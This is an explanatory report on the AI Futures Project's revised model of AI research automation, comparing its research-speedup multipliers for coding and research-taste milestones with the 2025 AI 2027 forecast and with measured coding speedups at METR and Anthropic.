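The model divides research into coding and research taste. Coding consists of many tasks of varying difficulty. As AIs improve, they can do more of them, and do each more efficiently. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still need people limit the speed of coding as a whole, as in Amdahl's law. Adding coders also has diminishing returns. Having 100 times as many coders speeds up coding about as much as having the same coders work 10 times faster.

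Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, X:

X = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labour and K is experiment compute, both adjusted for diminishing returns and measured relative to today. The weight on compute is α, and ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. That makes the inputs slight complements, so there is a limit to how much adding coding labour alone can speed up research. Lifland told AXRP that he thought unlimited coding labour would speed up research by about 15x in the model. The company could then write any code instantly, but would have the same chips and no better idea of which experiments to run.

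Taste has no such bottleneck. The company's research effort, E, is X multiplied by its research taste, so doubling taste doubles effort. Effort then improves software efficiency, S, which is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of training compute:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × E

The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Solving the equation shows that S grows in proportion to total past effort raised to the power of 1/β. The median β is 0.315, so to make its software 10 times more efficient, the company must raise its total effort to about 2.1 times (10^0.315) what it had already put in.

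Finally, multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the AIs are at coding and how good their taste is. Better AIs then do more research, and the loop starts again.

Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends mostly on taste. In the median case, a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AIs' taste by about 1.8x. The same gain requires 2.1x more total effort, so improvements in taste alone can't keep progress accelerating. Each doubling of the multiplier would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the 2025 forecast each doubling took about 30% less time.

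This is the main reason for the slower median takeoff, but the uncertainty is large. With Lifland's parameters, the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast. Even when the doublings slow down, the company can still reach superintelligence by adding compute.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a further delay to its model. A better algorithm is useful only once the company has trained an AI with it, so the model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, which the 2025 forecast did not do. The delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

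### Which inputs are still judgments

The estimated gap in research taste between the median and best researchers is now 3.7x instead of 3.25x, and it still comes mostly from asking people at AI companies. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed and puts the best researcher at the 99.9th percentile.

A later set of 12 answers improves on the original survey of eight by also covering researchers at the 90th percentile. If taste levelled off near the top of the human range, the step from the 90th percentile to the best researcher would be worth less per standard deviation than the step from the median to the best. The answers suggest that the two steps are worth about the same per standard deviation. This supports extrapolating a short way beyond the best human, but 12 opinions are weak evidence even about the human range and can't show what happens six standard deviations above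 it.

AI 2027 also estimates how quickly AIs will move through that range. It has no historical record for research taste, so it averages how long AIs took to go from ordinary to top human performance in other domains. Progress in taste could easily be slower than in those domains, because an AI learns taste from experiments that take time and compute, or faster, because far more money now goes into AI.

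Direct measurements may soon replace this inference. P-Zero Research has been developing an evaluation of research taste, and its early results led Lifland to raise his median-to-best gap from 3.7x to 4x, along with his estimate of how fast AIs' taste improves. According to Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Kokotajlo and Lifland, preliminary results put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. But much of research taste is deciding what to do when nobody can check the answer in advance.

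The parameters for coding and compute also rely on people's estimates of hypothetical situations, such as having a tenth of the compute. With the median values above and a 15x ceiling on coding, a company with a tenth of its experiment compute would work at about 36% of its current speed. That is close to the 40% the authors used for Method 2, so compute matters about as much in the new model as in the old forecast. The ceiling is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2x to about 200x.

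METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) removes much of the detail and still reaches broadly similar conclusions. In this model, the date when AI automates 99% of AI research depends most on how fast returns to software research diminish and how quickly automation rises with effective compute. At current rates of growth, the model's research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. These figures include the effect of growing compute, so they don't support a progress multiplier of 250 or 2,000, which holds compute fixed.

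### The new model's speedups beside 5x, 25x and 250x

The multiplier at each milestone varies between simulations, and the December post doesn't list typical values. The estimates below were calculated for this report from the equation for X, using the median ρ and Lifland's 15x ceiling, which together make α about 0.66. They assume today's balance between coders and chips.

| How much faster coding gets | How much faster research gets, with taste unchanged |
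|---|---|
| 2x | 1.26x |
| 10x | 2.0x |
| 32x | 2.7x |
| 100x | 3.5x |
| 800x | 5.0x |
| No limit | 15x |

For the superhuman coder (SC), the authors guessed in 2025 that coding would go about 100 times faster. That gives a multiplier of 3.5x, below the published 5x. Reaching 5x would take either 800x faster coding or a 45% improvement in the company's research taste. That improvement is a lot to expect from an AI that the authors thought would have the taste of a below-average researcher.

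The new model's main coding milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The AC doesn't have to match the SC's 30x speed and 30x copies, but coding would still go much faster than with people alone, because an AI that can do even the hardest coding tasks will probably be far better than people at most of the others. The August update puts the coding speedup at 32x in the full model's median case, and Kokotajlo's estimate is 20x. With coding sped up that much, research would go about 2.4 to 2.7 times faster.

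A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) adds research taste. In the model, a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. If the best researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median, the average is about 1.09 times the median, so replacing everyone with an AI as good as the best researcher multiplies the company's taste by about 3.4. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two more 3.7-fold gaps above the SAR, so its taste is about 51 times the median (3.7³) and 46 times the average.

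| Milestone | 2025 forecast | Rough estimate from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 5x | 3.5x |
| SAR | 25x | 9x to 12x |
| SIAR | 250x | 125x to 160x |

The lower figures in the last two rows are for coding that is 32 times faster, and the higher ones are for coding that is 100 times faster. A gap of 4x instead of 3.7x would raise the SIAR's estimates by about a quarter, but taste in the model grows more slowly as it approaches the limits of intelligence, which would lower the estimates.

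Part of the difference for the SAR comes from its new definition, which no longer requires 30x speed and 30x copies. A SAR now only has to qualify as an AC and make the company's taste as good as if everyone were its best researcher. Method 2 included a gain from having many fast researchers think about each experiment, but in the new model this gives no benefit beyond the quality of their choices. Someone who thinks that gain is real should expect a SAR under the old definition to give a speedup of more than 12x.

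Using an average is also questionable. A real company's best researchers probably influence its direction more than an average implies, so an AI that matched them would add less than 3.4x.

Better coding could also raise the estimates. The company would keep improving its coding AIs after the AC, and if its computing power grew faster than its staff during that time, a shortage of coders would slow it more and automation would help it more. With unlimited coding labour, the estimate would be about 51x for the SAR and almost 700x for the SIAR. The old values are therefore still possible in the new framework, but with the median parameters, the 25x seems to have been about twice as high as it should have been, and the 250x somewhat less than twice. The larger taste gap at the SIAR offsets some of the difference.

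### The error in the timelines model

The new model also corrects the mistake Lifland described in the 2025 timelines model. The earlier model ignored diminishing returns, so it treated a multiplier of 2 as a lasting doubling of the rate of software progress.

The new model's equation gives the size of the mistake. Suppose a company's research effort grows steadily, its software normally becomes three times more efficient each year, and AI then permanently doubles the company's research effort. Software progress is twice as fast at first, but the company uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Progress is only about 1.5 times as fast as usual after one year and 1.3 times after two, and it eventually returns to its normal rate.

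The table shows how much further along the company would be with AI than without it. The figures use a β of 0.315.

| Time since the multiplier reached 2 | Lead in the 2025 timelines model | Lead with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 0.7 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 1.7 years |

With diminishing returns, the lead never exceeds about two years. The multiplier would have to keep rising for progress to stay at twice its usual rate.

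The correction was one of several changes that moved the authors' forecast later. With median parameters, the date of the SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI research automation before the SC. That includes correcting the error about diminishing returns and lowering the estimates of how much AIs speed up research in that period. Another year comes from modelling experiment compute, which the old timelines model had left out. The remaining two come from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and from new parameter estimates.

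Lifland argued that the takeoff forecast avoided this error because its estimates of how long humans alone would take already include diminishing returns. His argument also works in the new model's equation. Getting from one milestone to the next requires the same amount of research effort whoever supplies it, so a company that produces effort five times as fast needs a fifth of the time. On AXRP, Lifland called this "comparing like to like".

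### What people have measured so far

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. These are the scenario's first multipliers that anyone can compare with reality. Nobody can observe a multiplier directly, because no company runs a copy of itself without AI, and most of the evidence is about coding rather than software research as a whole.

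The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, compute was mostly on pace, and the research speedup was at 17% of the predicted pace.

The low score of 17% mostly shows that the starting point was wrong. When they wrote AI 2027, the authors overestimated how much AI was already helping, partly because METR hadn't yet published the trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI. By February 2026, they thought the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of that year. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said there had been significant progress during 2025, but that the absolute level was hard to measure. The score also compares two estimates by the same people, neither of which is a measurement.

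In August, the authors estimated that overall progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with the research speedup still far behind the other measures. They now estimate the effects of publicly available AIs and companies' internal AIs separately, since a company may have better tools than it has released.

#### Coding speedups

The next table lists the main figures for coding and converts each into a research speedup using the same equation as before. The people who produced the figures did not make these conversions.

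| Source of the figure | Coding speedup | Implied research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second experiment with developers | 1.04x to 1.2x | 1.01x to 1.06x |
| Anthropic staff who used its coding tool most, September 2025 | 1.25x | 1.08x |
| Anthropic technical staff, survey cited in February 2026 | 2x | 1.26x |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4x | 1.56x |
| Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026 | 2x | 1.26x |

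METR timed people's work, but its sample probably left out many who benefited most. Anthropic's figures are self-reported by its staff. The surveys used different groups of respondents and different averaging methods, so the first two figures are hard to compare with the later ones. A commenter on the February grading noted that individual speedups reported in Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 4.6 model ranged from 30% to 700%.

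Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment based on all of this and on Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was multiplying AI researchers' labour by 1.7. Greenblatt's figure covers all research labour, and Kokotajlo assumes the figure for coding alone would be higher.

Only the highest measurement, Anthropic's self-reported 4x, converts to the scenario's 1.5x for early 2026, and self-reports are the kind of evidence most likely to be too high. The other measurements suggest that the real research speedup was below 1.3x, so the scenario's 1.5x was probably too high.

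To predict when the AC will arrive, the authors extrapolate the coding speedup, assuming that the gain above 1x grows exponentially. Anthropic's survey results rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain grew from 0.25 to 3, which would mean doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt think the trend is slower.

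On Kokotajlo's numbers, coding would be about 2.9 times faster at the end of 2026. The equation converts this to a research speedup of 1.4x, compared with 1.9x in the scenario. Coding would be 10 times faster around the end of 2027, which the equation converts to a research speedup of 2x if research taste doesn't improve.

#### Anthropic's findings about overall progress

Anthropic has also reported on its overall progress, which is closer to what the multiplier measures. It said that AI's effect on its pace was well short of a doubling, and five months later, in September 2026, it reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

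The finding is useful evidence against claims that AI had already transformed the pace of research, but it barely tests AI 2027. The scenario's multiplier doesn't reach 2 until after the end of 2026, so a company could report no doubling even if the scenario were exactly right. The finding is also compatible with the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for coding, since the equation converts that to well under 2x.

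Sustaining a doubled rate of progress is also harder than achieving a multiplier of 2. In the example above, the company's progress fell back to 1.5 times the usual rate within a year, even though its multiplier stayed at 2. Judging by the rate of progress alone would therefore underestimate how much AI was helping.

### Testing the multipliers before the milestones

Better data could test parts of the model before an AC exists. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's December blog post, Kokotajlo told a reader that he was eager for real-world data on current speedups to compare with the model's predictions. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a solid trend in coding speedups would be significantly better evidence than METR's measurements of the length of tasks AIs can complete.

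In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain why benchmark scores can't fill the gap. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas, and it is unclear how much higher scores translate into productivity at real companies. They propose 14 metrics instead, including staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, and the share of research budgets spent on capital. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they recommend using several together. Because companies hold most of the relevant data and may not want competitors to see it, the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting.

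The most useful evidence about the 5x would be measurements of coding speed and research progress at the same company over the same period. If coding became 10 times faster and research sped up by only 1.2x, the limit on how much faster coding can speed up research would have to be much lower than 15x, and an SC could not come close to 5x without better taste.

Current measurements can't show whether labour has a ceiling, because the speedups are too small. If labour had no ceiling, as in Method 2, but the gain from a slight coding speedup were the same as in the new model, a 2x coding speedup would make research 1.27 times as fast, compared with 1.26 times in the new model. No survey or trial could detect such a small difference. At the SC's 100x coding speedup, the version without a ceiling gives 4.8x and the new model gives 3.5x, so whether Kokotajlo and Lifland's original 5x was about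 right depends on a difference that can't be detected at current speeds.

The 25x multiplier for a SAR and the 250x for a SIAR are even harder to measure. No AI is known to have met the definition of an SC, let alone a SAR. The SAR multiplier depends on what happens when an AI with the taste of the best researcher chooses all of a company's experiments, which no company is known to have tried. To measure the SIAR multiplier, researchers would have to run the experiments an AI chose and see whether they learned far more than from the best human's choices.
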